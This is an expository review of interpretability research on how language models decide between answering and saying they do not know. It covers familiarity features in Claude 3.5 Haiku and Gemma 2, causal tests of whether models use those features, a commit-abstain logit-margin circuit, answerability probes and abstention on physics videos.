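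## The internal signal that a subject is familiar

Giving a model the option to say "unsure" can reduce the number of questions it answers correctly, but with the same prompt it says "unsure" to some questions and answers others. One explanation is that its response depends on whether it recognises the person or thing in the question. The model would then answer when an internal signal marks the name as familiar, and say "unsure" otherwise.

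Two groups of researchers found features that signal that a subject is familiar, and they altered models' behaviour by making large changes to the features' values. A later audit found that the best-known of these features have little effect at the values they normally take.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP layers with 30 million features, using the method of Ameisen and colleagues, and traced how the features active on a prompt raise or lower one another's activity. They then tested the traced effects by changing the same features in the original model.

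In one test, Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. It apologised and replied that it had no definite record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In ordinary text, a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so initial training rewards a plausible guess. Later training teaches the model to decline instead when it answers as an assistant.

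The formatting in every chat prompt activates a group of "can't answer" features, which raise the score of the first word of an apology, so the tendency to decline is present by default. The tokens of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen this tendency. If the model has learned about the person, as it has about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and inhibit both groups. Other features promote the names of sports at the same time, and the reply depends on whether a sport or the apology gets the higher score.

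A simplified example with invented numbers shows four possible outcomes. Suppose the apology starts with a score of 6, and a familiarity signal *k* lowers it to 6 − *k*.

| Question | *k* | Score of the apology | Score of the best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | 8 (basketball) | right answer |
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 6 | 3 (a guess) | declines |
| A paper by a famous researcher whose papers the model can't recall | 4 | 2 | 3 (a guess) | invented answer |
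| An obscure player's sport, which the weights hold | 1 | 5 | 4 (the right sport) | declines |

Only in the last row does the gate hide something the model knows.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by raising or inhibiting its features. When they raised the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, raising the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make it decline to answer.

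These changes were large. Lindsey and colleagues generally inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, although such features never fall below zero in an ordinary run. They describe the strengths they needed as "quite high" and conclude that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar names with missing facts

Haiku makes the error in the third row without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It said it couldn't name a paper with confidence when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

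None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Activating them made Haiku invent a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation. Several of the features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Strongly inhibiting these features increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model doesn't know the answer. A model that recognises a name probably knows something about the person, but not necessarily the fact in question. But this is a single example from a study that deliberately presents cases where its method worked. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

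*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Bielik family of Polish language models, supports the same distinction. It used activation dispersion, a measure of how activity spreads across a layer, to separate familiar names from invented ones. The measure can identify "Roman Lewandowicz", who doesn't exist, as unfamiliar. But among 42 well-known athletes, it predicted poorly which answers would be false, so it can't be used to detect when a model is about to give the footballer Robert Lewandowski an invented championship.

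### Familiarity latents in Gemma 2

The features in Haiku resemble latents that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, they collected facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They gave the base model, which has had no chat training, prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

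These labels are approximate. A model can correctly guess two attributes of an entity it has never encountered, or know facts about an entity other than those the questions cover. The labels also don't separate recognising a name from being able to state facts about the entity, though the two differ in the Karpathy example.

The researchers then ran each sentence through the model and recorded which sparse autoencoder latents were active at the last token of the entity's name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

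*s* = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A latent that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.6 for players. To find a latent that works for every type of entity, they compared each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. They chose a latent for known entities the same way, but subtracted the unknown share from the known share. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those would respond to much more than names.

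In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this procedure selected a known-entity latent at layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent at layer 15. The known-entity latent is active on "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity latent is active on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, the unknown-entity latents were active more often and the known-entity latents less often, as expected.

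### What steering the latents does

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it doesn't know. They changed the hidden state *x* by adding the latent's direction *d*:

*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

The scaling factor α was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The vector was added at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that follow the question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The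 effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In a further test, they changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the direction of the unknown-entity latent. Refusals fell sharply. This test doesn't push the hidden state to an extreme value, so in that respect it is better evidence than steering. But it removes everything that any layer writes along that direction, which may include much more than the latent's own signal.

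The sparse autoencoder learned its latents from the base model, but they also changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reuses an existing familiarity signal. That would fit the account of Haiku, in which the model first learns to recognize names and later learns a refusal that this recognition comes to control.

The latents may also act at an earlier step, when attention heads extract a fact from the hidden state at the subject's name. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads that do this, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. The latents could therefore affect the answer in two ways, by raising the score of a refusal or by stopping the fact from reaching the last token.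 In the second case, the model might give a wrong answer instead of declining.

Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for latents that predict errors when the model answers. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one whose activation before the answer began separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. In general text, this latent is active on statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. It may come closer to detecting whether the model can answer a particular question.

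### Four claims about a feature

Steering with a feature can work even if the model itself does not normally rely on that feature. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate the claim that the model relies on the feature into four claims and test each one on the Gemma latents. They measure knowledge abstention, which means giving no substantive answer because of stated uncertainty or ignorance. It excludes refusals of harmful requests.

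| Claim | Meaning for a familiarity feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Its value differs between known and unknown entities | Compare its values on new entities |
| Control | Changing it changes how often the model abstains | Steer it, and compare the value reached with its natural range |
| Sufficiency | Its ordinary value on unknown entities is enough to produce abstention | Installation |
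| Use | The model's abstention depends on it | Removal and rescue |

Installation and removal both exchange feature values between matched questions. Let *c*₀ be a question about a known entity and *c*₁ a question of the same type about an unknown one. The feature has the value *Z*₀ on the first and *Z*₁ on the second. *Y*(*c*, *z*) is 1 if the model abstains on question *c* with the feature set to *z*, and 0 if it answers. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention between unknown and known entities when nobody intervenes:

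Δ = average of *Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₀)

Installation puts the unknown entity's value into the question about the known entity, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li express each effect as a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = average of [*Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₀)] / Δ

removal = average of [*Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's ordinary value reproduces the whole difference, and a removal score of 1 means that removing this value eliminates the difference.

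Rescue starts with a change earlier in the network that makes an unknown entity look more familiar and so reduces abstention. With that change still in place, the researchers restore the feature to its original value at a later layer. If *Y*_U is the result of the early change and *Y*_R the result after restoration, then

rescue = average of (*Y*_R − *Y*_U) / average of (*Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*_U)

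The rescue score is the share of the lost abstention that returns. Removal and rescue can each miss a feature that the model uses, so Che and Li measure use by the higher of the two scores.

### The latents at their ordinary values

The Gemma latents passed the first two tests. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent with an AUC of 0.75. Repeating the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities raised abstention from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searches replies for typical refusal phrases, would have put abstention after steering at 92%, so the scoring may explain part of the near-total refusal in the original study.

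The results changed when Che and Li kept the unknown-entity latent near its ordinary values. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, they set the latent to one of two values at the last token of the name and changed nothing else.

| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near its 95th percentile on ordinary questions | 38.5% |
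| 117.8, the value that published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The value within the natural range added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and the extreme value added 12. The published steering, which changes several tokens, added 46. The two values can be compared fairly because both were applied at the same token, but editing one token is a weak test of a signal that might act at several.

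Installation and removal gave similar results. In 148 matched pairs, the model abstained on 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value made the model abstain on 13 questions it had previously answered and answer 8 on which it had abstained. The net increase of 5 abstentions is 12% of the difference between known and unknown entities.

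| Latent | Installation (95% interval) | Removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

Every interval includes zero, but the intervals are wide enough that either latent could account for a quarter or more of the difference. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on these latents, and it might have shown more use of them. The data do rule out the possibility that one latent carries most of the signal.

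Another test of the known-entity latent changed the name in the question. For example, a question about a video game could use its common name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, or the rare abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the known-entity latent. Copying the latent's value from the common name to the rare one changed accuracy by only −0.2 points, which suggests that the latent did not cause the improvement. Copying the whole hidden state at the same position raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so almost all the missing information was at that position but outside the latent.

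The method can detect effects at ordinary values. As a positive control, Che and Li computed a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the hidden state's position along this direction to its average on refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points. This control measures obedience to an instruction to refuse, which may be simpler than abstaining out of ignorance.

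### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

The latents might fail because the sparse autoencoder divides a real familiarity signal in the wrong way. To check, Che and Li computed directions without an autoencoder, by taking the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities at layer 15 in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Such a direction is "dense" because it can combine information from many latents. The table shows how many questions each model abstained on.

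| Condition | Gemma, of 148 | Llama, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no change | 45 | 120 |
| Known entity, unfamiliar value installed | 56 | 280 |
| Unknown entity, no change | 86 | 299 |
| Unknown entity, familiar value installed (removal) | 61 | 287 |
| Unknown entity, early change only | 64 | 249 |
| Unknown entity, early change and direction restored | 66 | 262 |
| **Installation score** | 0.27 | 0.89 |
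| **Removal score** | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| **Rescue score** | 0.09 | 0.26 |

In Llama, making a known entity look unfamiliar along this direction raised abstention almost to the usual rate for unknown entities, but making an unknown entity look familiar barely reduced abstention. In Gemma, making an unknown entity look familiar removed more than half of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities, but making a known entity look unfamiliar produced only about a quarter of it. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

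The Gemma direction did better than the latents on the same 148 pairs, especially on removal. This suggests that the familiarity signal is real but spread over more of the hidden state than either latent covers. But the low rescue scores suggest that most of the early change's effect reaches the answer by other routes.

For comparison, Che and Li applied the tests to 147 features that handle grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They help it choose "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". Installation and removal both scored 0.95, and rescue scored 0.88. When the researchers wrote the same feature values into the model in a different way, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, so even a good result depends partly on how the change is made. The results show that a set of features can pass all three tests, although grammar in a small model is an easier case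 than factual abstention.

### Detecting an unfamiliar name without controlling the reply

A signal that identifies unfamiliar names very well can still be a poor way to change the model's answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. The direction between the groups' average hidden states also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model invent more answers. Amplifying a latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its value.

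Galeone and colleagues explain this by comparing two directions built from the unembedding vectors of typical first words. The detection direction points from confident openings such as "The" towards cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction points towards words such as "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models.

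This geometry explains less than it seems to. Both directions use the token "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, which could by itself produce a small positive cosine. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined all the questions about invented entities, while Gemma, at 0.12, usually made up an answer. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict how well steering will work. Their detection direction still helped in Gemma, where it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on real entities.

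*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, repeated the search for a familiarity latent in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81, but steering with it did not improve the model's choices about when to decline. Switching off 200 latents raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered right answers from 8% to zero. The remaining replies fell from 30% to 23%, so about half of the additional wrong answers replaced right ones. If the latents had only controlled refusal, switching them off should have left the right answers intact.

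The gap between detection and control also appears outside familiarity. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered sparse autoencoder features by one, two and four standard deviations on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases for the selected features, compared with 46.6% for random features.

The result was different in a newer Gemma model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B from 126 Polish athletes, divided equally into well-known, obscure and invented ones. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity lowered the rate for the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Steering with random vectors of the same size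 mostly produced garbled text.

The added vectors were about 13% to 39% as long as a typical hidden state, compared with about 200% in the original Gemma 2 experiments. A familiarity direction can therefore control refusals without such extreme changes. But Brzezinka added the vector at every position during generation and tested it on the same athletes used to compute it. Brzezinka acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary familiarity signal influences its decision to decline.

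### How a real gate could fail the tests

A low score on installation, removal or rescue doesn't prove that the model has no familiarity gate. Several components may carry the same signal, just as Hochman and colleagues found more than one route for recalling many facts. If so, removing one copy would leave the others to produce the abstention, which could explain Llama's low removal score. But restoring one copy should then bring back much of the behaviour, and Llama's rescue score was only 0.26.

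Later components may also compensate for a change. Che and Li cite earlier experiments in which the rest of a network partly made up for missing attention heads or layers, an effect known as self-repair. Self-repair could make both the removal and the rescue scores too low.

A change at a single token may be too small. In the positive control, setting the refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Judged by the first result alone, this direction would also seem to play a minor part. In Haiku, the formatting activates the "can't answer" features, so a change confined to the last token of a name may miss much of the circuit.

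The toy table suggests another reason why installation can fail. If we give Jordan the familiarity signal of an invented person (*k* = 0), the score of the apology rises from 0 to 6, but "basketball" still scores higher, at 8. The gate works as described, but the model's support for the right answer is too strong. Raising the apology above 8 would take a negative *k*, which is outside the signal's natural range. This could be why activating the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and why Gemma's dense direction scored lower on installation than on removal.

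This argument doesn't defend the individual latents, because it implies that removal should work. Giving Batkin the familiarity signal for Jordan would lower the apology's score to 0, and a guess would easily outscore it. But the latents' removal scores were only 0.07 and 0.20. The more plausible defence is that the signal is distributed, so no single latent carries enough of it. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features rather than single ones, and the grammar features passed Che and Li's tests as a set of 147.

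The hypothesis of a distributed gate with backups and self-repair is hard to disprove, since any failed edit could have missed part of the gate. But researchers could test it by transferring the ordinary values of a whole group of familiarity latents, at the name and at all the tokens after it. If the hypothesis is right, most of the natural contrast should transfer too. None of these studies included that experiment.

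### Whether familiarity hides stored facts

There is strong evidence that language models represent how familiar a name is, and that in some models this representation can change whether they answer. The evidence that models rely on it in ordinary use is weaker. It comes mainly from removing Gemma's dense direction, where the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.77, and from removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights. The two published latents are better described as indicators of familiarity than as the mechanism that controls whether the model answers.

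A familiarity signal also doesn't automatically produce refusals. Brzezinka tested the largest model in each of four families on real and invented Polish people and places. Probes separated the real names from the invented ones in all four models, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. But three of the models never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52 to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about real cities. The connection between familiarity and declining therefore depends on how developers train a model and on the type of question.

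Most of this research concerns invented answers, where the familiarity signal lets the model answer although it lacks the fact. Much less is known about the opposite error, where a model declines to state a fact that its weights hold. Steering can produce that error for famous athletes, but this doesn't show how often it happens naturally. The closest natural test is the one with rare abbreviations, where the model knew more about a game than it could state when the question used an unfamiliar name. Raising the known-entity latent recovered none of the lost accuracy. Copying the whole hidden state recovered nearly all of it, but that state contains both the facts retrieved from the name and any familiarity signal outside the latent. The rare name may therefore have stopped the model from stating facts it had retrieved, or it may have failed to retrieve them.

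## How a model decides between answering and saying it does not know

A model should decline often enough to avoid making facts up, but not so often that it withholds facts it could state. Familiarity is only one influence on whether it answers or declines. Researchers have also studied how the model makes this choice, which begins as a competition between words that would start an answer and words that would start a refusal.

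A model can answer when it lacks the information, which is an unsupported answer, or decline when the information is available, which is a false abstention. As an invented example, suppose a model computes a number for each question and answers if the number is above a cutoff. The numbers are 5, 3, 1 and −2 for four questions it should answer, and 2, −1, −3 and −4 for four it should decline.

| Cutoff | Unsupported answers (of 4) | False abstentions (of 4) |
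|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2 |

Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a score that ranks the questions better than this one, which has an AUC of 0.81.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured such a number in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided each model's vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set has 17 tokens that typically open a refusal to answer, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unsure" and the "I" of "I don't know". Every other token belongs to the commitment set. If *c* is the commitment token with the highest logit and *a* is the abstention token with the highest logit, the commit-abstain margin is

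Δ = logit(*c*) − logit(*a*)

The model tends to answer when the margin Δ is zero or more. Nguyen and colleagues computed Δ before the reply began, and its sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases.

Direct logit attribution splits this margin into one term per component:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_K

Each *v* is the contribution of one attention head or MLP layer. The remaining term, κ, covers the starting vector and any constant terms. The contributions below are invented.

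| Component | Answerable question | Unanswerable question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Early MLP layer | +3.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Middle attention head | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| **Margin** | **+3.5** | **+1.5** | **+2.0** |

On the unanswerable question, the total reaches 4.5 before the late MLP layer subtracts 3. The late layer distinguishes the two questions well, but its correction is too small, so the model answers both.

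### What counts as unanswerable

Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern unsolved problems or future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions and declined about 29% of the answerable ones. Some models made one error more often than the other. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 11% of the unanswerable questions but declined 45% of the answerable ones, while Ministral 14B answered 36% and declined 9%.

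None of the three benchmarks isolates the kind of ignorance that matters most for stored facts, where people know a fact but a particular model doesn't. Two of them remove information from the prompt. KUQ relies on the model's memory, but its unanswerable questions are ones that nobody can answer. The labels also count every refusal of an answerable question as an error, even if the model doesn't know the answer and was right to decline.

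### Gates under opposing pressure

To find the components that influence the margin, Nguyen and colleagues first selected 72 to 87 heads and MLP layers per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They multiplied each one's output by an adjustable gate, a number between 0 and 1, and left the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusted only the gates, to minimise

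loss = −average[(2*y* − 1)Δ] − λ Σ *g*

Here *y* is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, and a higher *g* opens a gate further. The first term rewards high margins on answerable questions and low margins on unanswerable ones. The second term acts on all the gates at once.

Training began with λ at zero, then split into two runs, one with a positive λ that pushed all gates open and one with a negative λ that pushed them closed. Nguyen and colleagues labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They discarded components whose gates followed the pressure, or whose label was the same in fewer than eight of ten random starts. The remaining components, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of all heads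 and MLP layers, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone summed to a margin with the right sign in 88% of cases.

The two labels are easy to misread because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not on which way it pushes. If the values in the table were typical, the late MLP layer would tend to get the commitment label because its contribution is 2.5 higher on answerable questions, even though it is the only component that pushes towards abstaining. The middle head would get the abstention label even though it pushes the model towards answering both questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar component, which has the abstention label but always raises the margin.

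### Early commitment and late correction

The best evidence about timing, which doesn't depend on these labels, comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They added up the contributions layer by layer for two groups of unanswerable questions, those a model correctly declined and those it answered. In both groups, the total favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply for the declined questions, but for the answered ones it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the network before it fell. They conclude that models build up a commitment to answering early on and correct it too weakly later.

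Part of this result follows from the choice of questions. If a model answered, its margin was positive, so any late correction must have been too small to make the margin negative. The order of events is more informative, but direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, so an earlier layer may have detected the problem and a later one only expressed it.

Removing components gave mixed support. Averaged across the ten models, removing the components labelled as abstention-promoting changed the response from a refusal to an answer on 17.1% of all test questions, and from an answer to a refusal on 7.8%. Two models account for much of that average, and in four models more responses changed to refusals than to answers. Removing the components labelled as commitment-promoting also made models answer more, with 31.7% of responses changing to an answer and 3.4% to a refusal. It lowered the margin's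 AUC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components. The increase in answers makes sense if this group includes components like the late MLP layer in the example, though Nguyen and colleagues call it counterintuitive.

In another test, the researchers multiplied the components' outputs by up to 3. The table shows the average error rates on the half of the questions they had set aside for testing.

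| Amplified components | Unsupported answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment label | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention label | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one error and increased the other by a similar amount, much like moving a cutoff. But at factors of 10 or more, amplifying the components with the commitment label nearly eliminated false abstentions, while amplifying those with the abstention label left unsupported answers almost unchanged in eight models, even at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signal is too weak by itself. Such large factors push the hidden state far outside its natural range, so a simpler possibility is that the output becomes meaningless. Its first token would then almost always count as commitment, because the abstention set has only 17 tokens.

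### A policy that reads the components

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. Using its predictions to decide whether to answer or abstain raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4% and reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from these figures, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the benefit came from answering more of the answerable questions.

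Both errors fell because the network ranked questions better than the margin did, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.78 on the same test questions. A network given randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, which suggests that the selection matters. But a rival detector that uses whole hidden states was only about 2 percentage points less accurate than the new network. The margin was also tested with a fixed cutoff of zero, while the network's cutoff was calibrated on labelled examples, so some of the 12-point gain over the margin may come from a better cutoff. The average gain was 6.9 points on two benchmarks not used in training.

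The circuit can leave out components that change whether the model answers, as one of the paper's examples shows. Ministral 3B was given a passage about an election after which many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament. When asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", it replied that Labour's did not. The circuit's margin was −5.2, which favours abstaining, but the full model's margin was +1.4, which favours answering, so components outside the circuit must have added about 6.6. The benchmark counts the reply as an unsupported answer, although the reply corrects the question's false premise.

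### Whether the model knows that it does not know

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported answers as "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". They argue that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the hidden state must contain information about answerability. This is true, but that information could be about the question's topic or wording rather than what the model knows.

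*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, a benchmark of factual questions and questions with no definite answer, probes detected answerability with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 0.87, because many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical and use different vocabulary.

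A second dataset, CREPE, removes most of this shortcut. Its questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and some rest on a false premise. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on CREPE, while methods that read hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.78. Classifiers based on the model's confidence in its answer scored at most 0.58, and asking the model directly whether the premise was sound got at most 0.67. The hidden states therefore contain some information about false premises that is missing from the output, but much less than the SelfAware result suggests.

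Wagner also divided the SelfAware questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no definite answer. The signal grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones, and separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. This happened even when the probe's training data contained no wrongly answered questions. If the signal represented the model's own ignorance, it should have grouped the wrongly answered questions with the unanswerable ones. The signal therefore reflects the kind of question asked. A question about an obscure footballer's birthplace has a definite answer, so this signal would favour answering it whether or not the model had learned the fact.

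Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to challenge false premises, then counted how often it challenged the premises of 240 CREPE questions, 120 with false premises and 120 with sound ones. If the model knew which premises were false, this instruction should be enough to make it challenge them.

| When the model receives the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
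| On every question | 74% | 57% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| On the 35% that a probe selects | 42% | 14% |

When given the instruction every time, the model invented objections such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". With the instruction, Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones. The instruction made the models object more but hardly helped them choose when to object. The probe improved that choice, so the hidden states held useful information that the models did not apply when asked. This finding shows that answerability can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model knows that it does not know.

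### What follows the opening words

The commit-abstain margin depends only on the first token. In ordinary use, this token predicts the rest of the reply well, but changing it doesn't always change the decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* steered Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction just before it began to reply, on 30 questions it normally answered wrongly. With a steering vector about 0.9 times as long as the hidden state, 97% of the replies opened with typical refusal words, usually a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to answer. Writing the opening words into the reply without steering produced about the same share of refusals.

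The same steering left only 57% of replies correct on 30 questions that the model normally answered correctly, and made 30% wrong. Steering 30 refusals in the opposite direction turned 77% into wrong answers, so suppressing a refusal rarely produced a correct answer. But all of the model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, which it was unlikely to know about, so this test couldn't reveal many cases where the model refused despite knowing the answer. In contrast, the experiment that removed the "unsure" option did recover right answers about popular entities.

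### Videos with missing evidence

Models that process images show a similar gap between internal signals and replies. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tasks, each pair with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In some unanswerable versions, a wall hides the outcome. In others, the video stops before a seesaw tips or a die settles. A third group keeps the video intact but asks about something that isn't in it, such as a ball of a missing colour.

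Their main score multiplies accuracy on the answerable versions by the difference between two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable − abstention on answerable)

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. With an ordinary prompt, the best of 16 models scored 0.29. Most models did better when the prompt also allowed them to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, but the drawbacks varied widely between models.

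| Model | Abstains on unanswerable versions | Abstains on answerable versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

The large commercial models added many correct abstentions and few false ones, while Gemma added many false ones. The low abstention rates under the ordinary prompt depend partly on how a model interprets that prompt. It describes the model as part of a robot and requests a final answer, so a model could reasonably treat "Which side tips?" as a request for its best guess.

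Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one type of task and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, even after they chose the best layer for each test. The results were similar on pairs where the model had made up an answer to the unanswerable version, so the probes weren't just detecting that the model was about to abstain. Similar probes also worked in Gemma and LLaVA-Video.

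They then computed the average difference between hidden states for unanswerable and answerable versions, and added it to the hidden states while the model processed answerable versions from another type of task. The table shows how often the models abstained before and after this steering.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that permits "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
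| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

In Qwen, steering with the direction had almost no effect unless the prompt permitted abstention, even though the direction came from hidden states recorded without that permission. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the prompt controls whether an existing signal can reach the output. This restriction was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it isn't a general property of the models. The abstentions were also false, since the videos contained the answer. As with the familiarity latents, steering shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that the model uses it when it abstains without steering.

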